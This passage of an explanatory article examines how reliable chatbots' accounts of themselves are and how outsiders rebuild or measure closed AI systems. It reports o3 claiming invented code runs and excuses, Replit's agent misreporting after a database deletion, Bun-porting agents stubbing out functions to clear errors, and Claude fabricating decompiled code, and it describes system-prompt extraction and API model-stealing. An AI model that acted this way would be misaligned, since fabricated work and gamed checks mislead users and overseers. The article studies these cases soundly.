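The correction fits OpenAI's earlier *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), dated 8 July, which presents GPT-Live as the family of models behind ChatGPT Voice. Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) reported that these voice models would route queries to OpenAI's latest text models. By the time of the video, GPT-6 may have been one of the models Voice could call on, so the chatbot may have named a real part of the system, but it was wrong about which part was answering.

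The source of the name is unknown. GPT-Live-1 came out eight weeks before GPT-6 Astra, so its original training probably didn't include the launch. OpenAI might have updated the model since, or put the name in its context, perhaps in the instructions for delegating. Husk might also have mentioned GPT-6 first. If the name was in the instructions, the model misread accurate information about its own system, so a chatbot can describe itself wrongly even when its context holds the answer.

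An earlier false claim was much easier to spot. In April 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported on its tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. According to TechSpot, o3 claimed in one test to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the results into its answer, although it had no laptop. In another of Transluce's conversations, o3 claimed to have used code to find a large prime number. The number wasn't prime, and when the user pointed this out, o3 attributed the error to a copying mistake.

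Programmers often write truthfully that they ran something on their own machine or pasted the wrong number. A model that has learned to write like a programmer can produce the same sentences without having done either. Neil Chowdhury, a researcher at Transluce, suggested that the reinforcement learning OpenAI used for its o-series models might amplify problems that earlier post-training had reduced.

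Transluce also pointed out that the system discarded o3's private reasoning after each turn. When a user asked how the model had reached an earlier answer, that reasoning was no longer in its context, so it had to admit this or invent a method. Users easily miss the problem because they can still see the earlier answer and assume the model remembers producing it.

### System prompts that turned out to be real

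Models do better when the question is about text they have just received. In February 2023, users got Microsoft's new Bing Chat to recite a list of rules that gave its internal name as Sydney. Microsoft confirmed to The Verge that the rules were genuine and were part of a list it was still changing. Without that confirmation, users could not have ruled out that the model had invented the list, since its training data surely included text about chatbots with secret instructions.

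In a more recent case, in February 2025, users noticed an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed the change. He blamed an employee who had made it without asking anyone and said the company reversed it once people pointed it out. xAI let users see the prompt but didn't start publishing official copies until that May, so users were relying on what Grok displayed.

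The content of the instruction makes this unusually good evidence. A model inventing a system prompt is much less likely to include an order to protect two named people from criticism than instructions to be helpful, accurate and safe. A company would probably use those general instructions too, so a match on them would be weak evidence. Users had also posted the text before xAI confirmed it, so Grok couldn't have copied it from the confirmation.

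Readers can now make a similar check without waiting for an employee to comment, by comparing what Claude recites with the prompt Anthropic has published for the same model and date. The most useful lines to compare are those the model couldn't have learned in training, because old system prompts are on the web and a model may have memorised one. For example, if Opus 5 reproduces the published prompt's paragraph about the export-control suspension word for word with web search off, it is almost certainly reading its context.

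A difference between the system prompt a model outputs and the published one is harder to interpret than a match, because Anthropic doesn't publish every version and a model may shorten or paraphrase a real passage. If the model repeats the disputed lines word for word in a fresh conversation, they may come from an unpublished version or from an old prompt that it has memorised.

Even a perfect recitation of a chatbot's prompt reveals only its instructions. When Microsoft confirmed the Sydney rules, readers learned how the company wanted Bing Chat to behave, but not how many layers its network had or how its servers divided up the work. An accurate recitation is therefore no reason to believe what a chatbot says about its architecture.

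### Files from an agent's own computer

An agent can also report accurately on files it opens. Manus, an agent from a Chinese startup, works in a sandbox, a virtual computer separate from the company's other systems. In March 2025 a user asked Manus for files from that computer and received them. The files included code for running the agent and descriptions of its tools, and indicated that Manus used Anthropic's Claude.

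Yichao Ji, a cofounder of Manus, confirmed that users could access their own sandboxes and that the product used Claude and modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. He explained that the company had made little effort to hide the sandbox code because that code only received commands from the agents.

Ji also said that the prompts people had obtained by asking Manus for them were mostly hallucinations. Users exchange messages with one agent, which carries out tasks and doesn't receive the details of the others, such as the planning agent. It could hand over a real file from the sandbox, but when someone asked for the planning agent's instructions, it had no copy to read and made something up. Like Replit's agent, it gave both accurate and invented information about the product it was part of.

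A search tool doesn't help a chatbot describe itself if the search returns irrelevant results. In July 2025 xAI explained why its new model, Grok 4, gave disturbing answers when users asked for its surname. Grok had no surname, so it searched the web. According to the company's statement, quoted by Willison, the searches found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Grok did use a tool and may have reported the result faithfully, but the page was about an embarrassing episode, not its name.

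Across these cases, the accounts that held up were about text the model had received or files it had opened, and most of the false ones were about things it could not see. ChatGPT Voice may be an exception, if its instructions did mention GPT-6. One way to judge a chatbot's description of its own system is therefore to ask how the information could have entered the conversation. A system prompt is given to the model as text, but Replit's agent had no obvious source of information about backups until the company gave it the documentation.

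### Telling a real file listing from an imitation

A language model can write a convincing directory listing, with columns of names, sizes and dates, without opening any files, because its training data contains huge numbers of such listings. The result may look identical to a listing from a model that can open files. Round file sizes or suspiciously tidy dates may hint that a listing is invented, but a capable model can avoid both.

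The best check is the tool log. When a model uses a tool, it writes a structured request, which software outside the model carries out. The software adds the result to the context as a separate entry. Many products show these entries in a panel users can open, and developers who use a model through its API can record them directly. If a listing has no matching entry, the model wrote it without using a tool to retrieve it.

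The log has to come from that outside software, because a model can write something that looks like a terminal session, with commands and output, in an ordinary reply. Analytics India Magazine cited "the AI's own logs" as confirmation that the Replit agent's deletion was irreversible, but that claim appears to have come from the agent's messages to Lemkin. A real log could have shown the deletion command, but not the agent looking up the backup policy in Replit's internal documentation, which it had no access to.

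If there is no log, the user can test the agent with a value it couldn't guess. If the user can add files to the sandbox without going through the agent, they can name a new file with 12 random hexadecimal characters (the digits 0–9 and the letters a–f) and ask the agent to list the folder. There are 16¹², or about 281 trillion, possible names, so if the right one appears, the agent almost certainly read the folder.

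The random file's name must not appear anywhere in the conversation, including in an upload notice, or the model could copy it. The file should also be in the same folder and the same listing as the files the user cares about. Otherwise the agent could read the test file properly and invent the rest later. Even then, a model could in principle add false names to a real listing, so the user should also open the important files.

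A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint that can be used to check the file's contents. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 hexadecimal characters, and changing a single letter of the file gives a completely different result. If the user has a copy of a file that should be in the sandbox, the user and the agent can each compute its hash, and the user can compare the results. A model without a tool can write 64 plausible characters, but it has practically no chance of guessing them all correctly. It might have memorised the hash of a popular download, so a file whose hash nobody has published makes a better test.

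Often the user has no copy of the file in question, but can ask for the file and its hash, then compute the hash of the file that arrives. If the two hashes match, the file arrived unchanged. The match doesn't prove that the company wrote the file, because an agent with a coding tool could write a fake configuration file and correctly compute its hash.

Repeating the request in new sandboxes gives some protection against mistaking an invented file for a real one. A file that comes with the sandbox should usually have the same hash every time, while a long invented file rarely will. Some real files change between sessions, for example because they contain the time or a session number, so a different hash is a reason to compare the two files line by line before calling either fake.

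These checks can show that a file was on the computer the agent was using. For Manus, that computer held part of the software that connects the agent to its tools. The leaked source of Anthropic's Claude Code is also for the program that runs on a user's machine. Neither includes the model's weights or the server code that runs the model. A user who finds a file called model_server.py in a sandbox still has to check whether anything runs it, because the agent may have written it for an earlier request.

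### Which incidents get reported

The incidents above can't show how often chatbots are wrong about themselves, because false statements are more likely to be reported. A chatbot that wrongly insists "seventeen" has three e's is more newsworthy than one that correctly gives its name. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of chatbots' checkable statements about themselves are false and that a false statement is 50 times as likely as a true one to get into the news. About 85% of the statements in the news would then be false.

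The number of articles is also a poor measure of the strength of the evidence, because most of the coverage of Replit came from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. The Stack noted that he didn't publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events. Accounts of the recovery still differ. Fortune (2025) describes it as manual, while Lemkin wrote on X that the rollback had worked, in a post that LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces. Either version contradicts the agent's claim, but readers can't reconstruct exactly what information the agent had when it made the claim.

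The corrections also come largely from the companies, which have their own interests. Masad's explanation about missing documentation is plausible, and SaaStr accepted it, but it also pointed to a problem Replit could fix quickly. Ji had a reason to dismiss the prompts people had obtained from Manus, since rivals could use real ones. Babuschkin's confirmation deserves more weight because it embarrassed xAI.

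The largest gap in this record is that it includes only statements outsiders could check. Users can try a rollback, and companies sometimes publish their prompts, but companies rarely publish a cache setting or the number of layers in a closed model. A statement about either, true or false, will probably never become an incident. The pattern may therefore look somewhat cleaner than it is, because the information in a model's context tends to be what outsiders can verify. The Replit and Manus cases help because outsiders learned something about both what the agent had been able to read and what it had not.

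## Rebuilding a closed system from public descriptions

When a company publishes too little about its system for outsiders to check, some people try to learn about the system by building their own version from public descriptions, observed behaviour or both. A reconstruction can match what the original does, how well it does it, or how its developers built it. People often assume that a reconstruction that matches in one of these ways matches in all three.

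### What a successful copy proves

Suppose a company sells a closed chatbot that summarises contracts, and an outside developer builds a copy that writes summaries with the same layout and tone and refuses the same requests. This proves that the copy's design can produce that behaviour, but other designs might produce it too.

The copy might instead match the original's performance, finding just as many of the important clauses even if its summaries look quite different. This would refute a claim that such accuracy requires a secret method, but the company might still use one.

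To show that the copy has the same design, the developer needs information about the original's internals, such as official documentation, a leaked file, or a measurement that would give different results for different designs.

Two systems can also share a design but behave differently. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor launched a model, Composer 2. Moonshot AI confirmed in a post that Willison quoted that it came from the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. Cursor had continued Kimi's pretraining and then used a large amount of reinforcement learning. Such training normally leaves a network's architecture unchanged, so the two models probably have the same layers. A user who compared only their answers could easily have concluded that they were unrelated.

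### Copying ChatGPT's style

The best-known early test of copied behaviour used distillation. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-2 and Meta's LLaMA on ChatGPT's outputs, most of which were already on the web. The data included about 50,000 dialogues from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research dataset and 10,000 examples from Discord servers.

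About 70 crowd workers then compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The researchers left out coding questions because crowd workers couldn't judge the answers reliably.

The copies did much worse on tests with known answers. On Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before the training and 15 after it. ChatGPT scored 31. The training had mostly taught the model to write like ChatGPT:

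| Feature of the answers | LLaMA before training | LLaMA after the most training | A second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Includes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

The last column shows how closely ChatGPT matches itself when it answers the same prompt twice, which is a rough upper limit for any copy. By these measures, the imitation was nearly perfect. In one example, a copy explained a machine-learning method with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, just as ChatGPT did, but the explanation was completely wrong. Someone who didn't know the subject would have had trouble noticing, and someone reading generated serving code for a system they have never seen has the same problem.

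Copying a narrow skill worked much better. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the same LLaMA model on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in the test, its score rose from 20 to 27, compared with ChatGPT's 31. They concluded that a broad copy would need far more data or a stronger starting model.

Open-weight models are now much stronger than LLaMA was in 2023, and developers can collect far more chatbot output to train them on. Anthropic's distillation complaint involves 16 million exchanges, compared with fewer than 100,000 examples in the 2023 experiment, though the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the accused companies' models learned.

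DeepSeek provided better evidence in January 2025, when it published its reasoning model R1 and distilled it into six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families. One, with 32 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on a mathematics competition. Distillation can therefore pass on real ability as well as style, at least when a strong student model is trained on long worked solutions. It is hard to tell how much distillation contributes to the leading models of 2026, because developers seldom disclose how much of their training data came from other companies' models.

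A student model can imitate its teacher very well and still have a different architecture. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, while its six students are much smaller dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Gudibande and colleagues likewise chose GPT-2 and LLaMA before training on any ChatGPT answers, so those answers could not affect the number of layers. Even if one of their copies had matched ChatGPT word for word, it would still have had the architecture that OpenAI designed for GPT-2 or Meta designed for LLaMA.

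### Guesses about o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company named reinforcement learning as the main technique but published few details about its use, and hid the model's full reasoning from users. Researchers who wanted to reproduce o1 had to guess the missing details.

Many researchers trying to reproduce OpenAI's o1 guessed that it involved tree search, in which one model proposes several next steps in a solution, another scores each step, and the search continues from the highest-scoring steps. *O1 Replication Journey*, a progress report from October 2024, describes building such trees for mathematics problems. To score the steps, the team considered an open-source reward model and OpenAI's own o1-mini. Some public evidence supported the guess, because OpenAI had earlier released a dataset of mathematical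 solutions with a rating for every step.

The second report, *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024), explains how the team turned the trees into training text. The team kept some of the wrong steps and had language models point out the mistakes, so the text read like someone noticing an error and going back. In December, *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) set out a full roadmap to o1 with four parts: giving a model human-like reasoning habits, designing rewards, searching for solutions, and learning from the results. It described existing open projects as parts or variants of this roadmap.

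The second report also described a shortcut, which was to train a model on o1's outputs. The resulting model surpassed o1-preview, the early version of o1, in mathematics. This approach required no theory of how o1 worked, so its success was not evidence that o1 used tree search or any other particular method.

Then DeepSeek published R1 along with an account of its training. The reinforcement learning mainly rewarded correct final answers and a required format, without tree search or a model that scored each step. R1 got 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for o1. DeepSeek had tried both methods without success, but cautioned that other teams might still get them to work.

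R1 made o1's performance much weaker evidence for tree search. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher in late 2024 thought a team would reach o1's level with probability 0.80 if it used tree search and 0.20 if it didn't. That likelihood ratio of 4 would raise a 50% prior to 80%. After R1, the researcher might raise the second probability to 0.70. The ratio would then be about 1.14, and the same prior would rise only to about 53%.

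R1 doesn't prove that OpenAI built o1 without search. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, wrote after R1's release that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1, but he didn't list them. OpenAI could have used search to prepare training data, for example, and reached the same level with a more complicated method. R1's base model may also have learned from OpenAI's outputs on the web, in which case simple reinforcement learning contributed a little less to R1's performance than it appears.

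The roadmap was a sensible reading of the public evidence in December 2024. A language model that had learned from these papers would probably have included a tree search if asked to write o1's training code. The code might have worked, but nobody outside OpenAI could have said whether OpenAI had used a tree search to train o1.

### From a paper to working code

A research paper describes its method in far more detail than a system card describes its system, so the method should be much easier to rebuild. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, April 2025) gave AI agents 20 machine-learning papers and asked them to write all the code and reproduce the results. Agents could search the web but not use the original code. The researchers found ten violations of this rule in 646 runs and scored those runs as zero.

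For each paper, the researchers worked with one of its authors to break the task into small requirements, 8,316 in total. A language model judged whether each was met, and the score was a weighted average. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people with PhD-level training in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts. OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6% on the same three papers.

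Coding agents have improved enormously since those scores were recorded, but the test's design is still informative. The researchers found that papers omit details, so they wrote an addendum for each one with clarifications from its authors. Someone rebuilding a closed chatbot can't ask its developers for such clarifications. One typical requirement in the test is to fine-tune a model with the settings in the paper's appendix. If the paper had omitted those settings, even an excellent programmer would have had to guess them or search for values that gave similar results.

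PaperBench also has a cheaper version that grades only whether the code appears to implement the method correctly, without running it. o1 scored 43.4% on this version. Its scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48, so code that looked right was a fairly weak predictor of success on the full task. Even on the full task, an agent has more help than someone imitating a chatbot, because the paper reports results that a faithful copy should reproduce. Someone rebuilding a closed company's cache or router usually has no published results to check against.

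*What Makes AI Research Replicable* (October 2025), a follow-up, stopped its agents after an hour because some agents in the original tests had improved little beyond that point. It focused on giving agents technical knowledge in a form they could run. It used the cheaper version of the test, so its scores measure how well agents write the code, not whether they reproduce a paper's findings.

A low score on PaperBench can come from missing information, weak programming or both. The addenda filled some of the gaps in the papers, so the agents' limited skill probably caused much of the failure in 2025. A project in which a capable model had nearly all the information helps show how much information matters.

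### Porting Bun with the source available

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript software, including Claude Code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025.

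Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express the Zig patterns used in Bun in Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide. Another group of Claude agents traced how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. One agent wrote each new file, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections.

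At first none of the new code worked. Reorganising it exposed about 16,000 compiler errors, and some agents tried to remove them by replacing the broken functions with empty ones. Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions to stop this. The agents then worked through Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks. The tests are in TypeScript, so they worked on both the Zig and Rust versions. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23, and by 14 May the tests passed on every supported platform.

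Even with access to the original code, the agents wrote plausible code that was wrong. In one case, the new code passed a piece of memory to another part of the program to close, then freed it too early. The memory would later have been freed a second time, which can crash a program. The code compiled, but a reviewing agent caught the problem.

Willison put the cost of the translation from Zig at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Money alone wouldn't have produced the same result for a closed system. Claude could read the Zig code to find out what each function did, and use the tests to find errors in the translation. A developer who wants to rebuild a chatbot's servers from a system card has neither the code nor the tests.

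The comparison with PaperBench isn't a controlled experiment, because Sumner used a much newer model and translation is a different task from rebuilding a method. A better test would give one model the same unfamiliar program in two forms, as source code and as a published description, then run the same hidden tests on both results. The difference in scores would measure how much the information missing from the description mattered.

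The port also shows how little a product's behaviour may reveal about its construction. Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June 2026. It started 10% faster on Linux, but otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change. An outsider who had correctly worked out that Claude Code ran on half a million lines of Zig would have been wrong after the switch, and would have seen almost no sign of it.

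### Working backwards from a finished program

Sometimes outsiders have the finished program but not its source code. The program contains the instructions the computer follows, but usually not the programmers' comments or most of the names they chose. A language model can help reconstruct readable code from the program, and someone who has the program can check the result against it.

In March 2026 Willison gave Claude a copy of Turbo Pascal 3.02A, a 39,731-byte programming tool from the 1980s. Claude divided it into 17 labelled parts and produced annotated code for them. Willison asked another model, GPT-5.4, to look for obvious hallucinations. It found none, so he published the result.

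A reader who knew the programming language then searched the original file for some of the instructions Claude had listed and found none of them. When Willison gave Claude this criticism, it agreed and estimated that it had invented the code for roughly half of the program. That share is only Claude's estimate, but the search proved that at least some of the code was fabricated. The second model's review had given false reassurance, since it missed fabrications that a simple search could reveal.

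Chris Lewis uses a much stricter method to reconstruct old Nintendo 64 games. Willison (2025) quotes his explanation in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*. The method is to infer what a piece of the game does, write code for it in C, and compile that code with the same tools and settings as the original. The result must contain exactly the same instructions in the same order, so comparing it with the original reveals anything Claude invented that changes the instructions.

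An exact match still doesn't recover the original source code, because different C programs can compile to identical instructions. Lewis also wants code that a developer of that period would plausibly have written. Compiling the code shows whether the instructions match, but nobody can confirm the style without the original source. Outsiders can't even check for matching instructions with a chatbot's servers, because they don't have the finished program.

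### The Claude Code leak

In 2026 an accidental leak let people check some reconstructions of a current commercial product against its source code. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code on 30 March with a file that let people recover its original source. More than 512,000 lines in about 1,900 files became public. Anthropic confirmed the leak, which Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune the next day. In *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (Axios, 2026), a spokesperson called the leak a packaging mistake and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data.

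Much of the program's logic had never been secret, because Claude Code runs on users' own computers. According to Savchenko's *Claude Code's Source Didn't Leak. It Was Already Public for Years*, Anthropic had always distributed it as JavaScript. A tool had removed the spacing and shortened the names, but left prompts and tool descriptions in plain text. Savchenko sells software that hides code more thoroughly, so he has a reason to stress how exposed the code was, but anyone with a copy can check these points.

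Several people had already used AI to make the shortened code readable. In 2025 the programmer Geoffrey Huntley, writing as ghuntley, described using a language model for this in *Yes, Claude Code can decompile itself. Here's the source code*. Savchenko later had Claude explain the same kind of file, though another company's model could have read it too.

The reconstructions got the basic design right. In August 2025, PromptLayer's *Claude Code* (2025) described a single loop in which the program runs each tool the model requests and returns the result, until the model answers without requesting another. *The Anatomy of Claude Code And How To Build Agent Harnesses*, which traces a request through the leaked source, also finds that one main function drives the whole agent. This match is only weak evidence of careful reconstruction, because most coding agents have such a loop.

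That walkthrough compares the leaked code with a small imitation of Claude Code that its writer had built earlier. The core patterns were much the same, but the writer concluded that the imitation "was not close". The real program was more complex and more robust. The imitation had the general structure of a coding agent, which anyone could learn from public sources, but lacked much of what Anthropic had added.

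The leak also revealed things that readers of the shortened code had missed or couldn't have recovered. Savchenko lists the programmers' comments, the original file names and the layout of the whole project. The leaked code also contained dozens of switches for features that Anthropic had apparently finished but not released. Watching the product at work would not have revealed a feature that was switched off for everyone.

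Savchenko's list includes decoy tools, which Claude Code could insert to spoil the data of anyone collecting its outputs for distillation. Someone who reconstructed the program from recorded traffic might copy a decoy as if it were a real feature, and the recording would seem to confirm that it was real.

Some details in the earlier accounts were probably misreadings. PromptLayer called the main loop "nO", a message queue "h2A" and the part that summarises long conversations "wU2", and presented "nO" as a codename. These look much more like the short names that an automatic tool assigns when it compresses a program. If so, the names were in the file, but Anthropic's engineers didn't choose them, and they could be different in another version. Savchenko found what seems to be a real codename, "tengu", at the start of hundreds of event names.

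Other differences are harder to judge. PromptLayer wrote that Claude Code ran at most one sub-agent (a helper that takes on part of a task) at a time, and that sub-agents couldn't start others. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a September study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes three levels of coordination in Claude Code, up to a full coordinator mode. Anthropic could have added these in the intervening year. PromptLayer's account is also inconsistent, since it lists trying several approaches in parallel as a common use of sub-agents. Settling the question would require a copy of the program from August 2025, because the version that leaked in March 2026 was seven months newer.

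The shareAI-lab project, which used Claude Code to analyse the shortened code of version 1.0.33, was more open about its errors. The blog post *reverse engineering Claude Code* (2025) reproduces the project's warning that the analysis was not fully accurate and that Claude had hallucinated to some extent because the code was so messy. The warning gives no error rate. Researchers could calculate one by checking each of the project's claims against the distributed file for the same version. The leaked source alone wouldn't be enough, because it is version 2.1.88 and so much had changed by then.

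After Claude Code's source code leaked, copying the program was quick. The Engineer's Codex article *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak* reports that one developer used OpenAI's Codex to port it to Python. AI made the programming fairly easy, as it had for Bun, and the leak provided the missing information.

All of this concerned the client program, not Claude's weights or serving code. A developer with all 512,000 lines could rebuild the client exactly but would still need Anthropic's servers, or another model, to get an answer from it.

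## Measuring a closed system from outside

Anyone who can query a closed model can measure its answers, and some measurements depend on the real system regardless of what the model writes about itself. If a system prompt falsely stated that the model's network was twice its real width, the model might repeat that figure, but the real network would still calculate the scores used to choose each word of the reply.

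### The width of the network

Most language models reduce the context to a list of d numbers, where d is the network's width, or hidden dimension. In the last step, the model multiplies this list by a fixed matrix, W. W has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so the result is one score per token. A vocabulary can have 100,000 tokens while d is only a few thousand, so the scores can't all vary independently.

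Here is a toy model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of 2, answering three prompts:

```
    W              H                Q
  1   0                         1   0   3
  0   1    ×    1  0  3    =    0   1   2
  1   1         0  1  2         1   1   5
  2  -1                         2  -1   4
```

Each column of H is the internal list for one prompt, and each column of Q holds the four scores for that prompt. An outsider who sees only Q can notice that its third column is three times the first plus twice the second. Any further prompt would also give some combination of the first two columns. The number of independent columns in a matrix is its rank, so the general rule is:

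Q = W × H, and therefore rank(Q) ≤ d

The rank equals d if W and H each have rank d, which requires at least d prompts. Computers round their results, so the extra columns are never exact linear combinations of the others. Researchers therefore look for the point where additional dimensions contribute only rounding error.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) first tested this method on six open-weight models. Five of the measured widths were within 1 of the true width. The sixth, for GPT-2 Small, was 757 instead of 768 because that model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

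With OpenAI's permission, the researchers then measured five of its closed models. The widths were 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, and each of these measurements cost $2 or less in queries. The other two models were versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right but asked the researchers not to publish the last two.

In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) applied the same principle to another version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated its width at between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and corrupted outputs make a network look wider than it is. About 500 corrupted outputs could explain the gap. The guess is reasonable, but some models have widths that aren't powers of two, such as babbage-002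 (1,536) and Phi-4 (5,120). Readers can't check the guess because OpenAI hasn't published the width.

Knowing a model's width also leaves much of its design unknown. Finlayson and colleagues point out that most known models with a width of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters, but a mixture-of-experts model of the same width could have many more.

These measurements relied on programming interfaces that revealed enough about the token scores. OpenAI and Google have since changed theirs to block the method or make it more expensive. A company could also fake the result. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide by adding random numbers to its final step. The rule also assumes a particular kind of last layer. Even with such a layer, according to *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026), the rank overstates how many dimensions the information has if the network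 passes that information through a narrower nonlinear step just before the layer.

### Parameter counts from obscure facts

A language model has to store arbitrary facts, such as a person's birthday or the year a small museum opened. Storing the year takes about 9 bits. Experiments suggest that language models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of facts per parameter, so a model that knows more obscure facts should have more parameters.

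*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a closed model's size from its score on a test of factual knowledge. The test had 1,400 questions, later reduced to 1,311, at seven levels of obscurity. Some are about when a bridge opened, and others are about a computer scientist's research field and require one piece of evidence, such as a paper or a co-author. To relate score to size, Li tested 93 open-weight models and found that each tenfold increase in parameters added about 15.9 percentage points to the score. For mixture-of-experts models, the score followed the total number of parameters more closely than the number active for each token.

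To measure the error, Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others. Half of the predictions were within a factor of 1.48 of the truth, and 86% were within a factor of 3. The worst predictions were about 490 billion parameters for Nemotron-70B and about 18 billion for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion.

Li estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, and that Claude Fable 5 has 3.5 trillion, with a range of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because hardly any open models above a trillion parameters were available to calibrate the estimates at that scale.

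Refusals also distort the size estimates, because declining a question scores the same as being unable to answer it. At 15.9 points per factor of ten in size, a model that declined 10% of the questions but could have answered them correctly would have its size underestimated by a factor of about 4.3. This probably explains why the estimates for Claude Opus fall from about 1.3 trillion for version 4.6 to 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Li notes that the later versions refuse far more often and treats such figures as lower bounds. Training a model to say when it can't answer makes its self-descriptions less likely to mislead, but if it also refuses questions it could answer, its size is harder to measure.

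The first version of the paper estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Two readers, who go by Sturb and LawrenceC, reran the code and reported two serious problems in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*. Wrong answers were supposed to lose points, but the code raised any negative score for a difficulty level to zero, which the paper said it didn't do. This raised the scores of small models, which guess more, and so inflated the estimates for large ones. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answers. Fixing both problems cut the estimates for the top closed models from around 10 trillion to around 1.5 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC don't trust the 1.5 trillion figure either, and take the drop as a sign of how sensitive the method is.

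Li accepted the criticism and said an AI agent had helped produce the paper, code and dataset in about four days. He listed ten combinations of scoring rules and reference models, which produced estimates for GPT-5.5 of 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and wrote that the method "cannot reliably estimate" the sizes of closed models for now. The current estimates come from his revised version, which drops the penalty for wrong answers and removes many of the faulty questions. Its range for GPT-5.5 contains all ten earlier estimates.

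The idea behind the test held up better than its numbers. Both analyses found that, among open models of a given size, knowledge of obscure facts had not improved noticeably since 2023, but scores on GPQA Diamond, a science test that depends more on reasoning, rose by about 2 points a month. An outsider who estimated size from GPQA Diamond scores would mistake better training for more parameters.

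### Training dates and shared ancestry

Shankar estimated models' training cutoffs with a quiz about dated events. Each question had eight possible answers, so a model's score should fall to about 12.5%, the rate expected from guessing, for events after its training data ends.

This method puts the knowledge cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models at about the end of February 2026, and that of Anthropic's models from Opus 4.7 onwards at around late December 2025. Shankar suspects that those Anthropic models all came from the same pretraining run. But two separate runs on the same text would have the same cutoff, so the quiz alone can't confirm this.

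Shankar's results also conflict with the date Anthropic gives for Opus 5. The company says the model's knowledge ends in May 2026, but Opus 5 did no better on events after January than models with January cutoffs. Shankar got the same result when he asked about versions of programming packages. Perhaps Anthropic added only a little newer text, or text on subjects he didn't test. People also keep writing about an event for months after it happens, so a quiz can miss the last few weeks of a model's data. Shankar warns that some of his interpretations could be completely wrong.

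Li's test offers some independent evidence about ancestry, because related models tend to give the same wrong answers. When GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro both got an obscure question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time. For models from different companies, the median rate was zero. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 matched on eight of nine such questions. Anthropic has described 4.1 as a post-training update of 4, so the method gave the right result in a case outsiders could check.

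Opus 4.6 and 4.7 gave no matching answers to 15 questions, which fits Shankar's suspicion that a new run began around 4.7. Fifteen questions is a small sample, but the two methods rely on different information, so their agreement is stronger evidence than a second quiz of the same kind would be. The result also shows a legitimate use for fabrications, since a pattern of shared invented answers can reveal something about a model's ancestry even though a single one can't.

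### Training data from the tokenizer

A tokenizer splits text into tokens before the model receives it. Most developers build theirs with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly joins the most common neighbouring pair in a large sample of text. The order of the joins therefore contains information about that sample. Companies often publish the tokenizers of closed models so customers can estimate their costs.

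Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pair "t" and "h" occurs 30 times per thousand pairs in English and 5 times in computer code. A semicolon followed by a line break never occurs in English but occurs 20 times per thousand in code. If the tokenizer joined the semicolon pair first, that pair must have been at least as common in the whole sample. Writing c for the share of code:

20c ≥ 5c + 30(1 − c), so c ≥ 2/3

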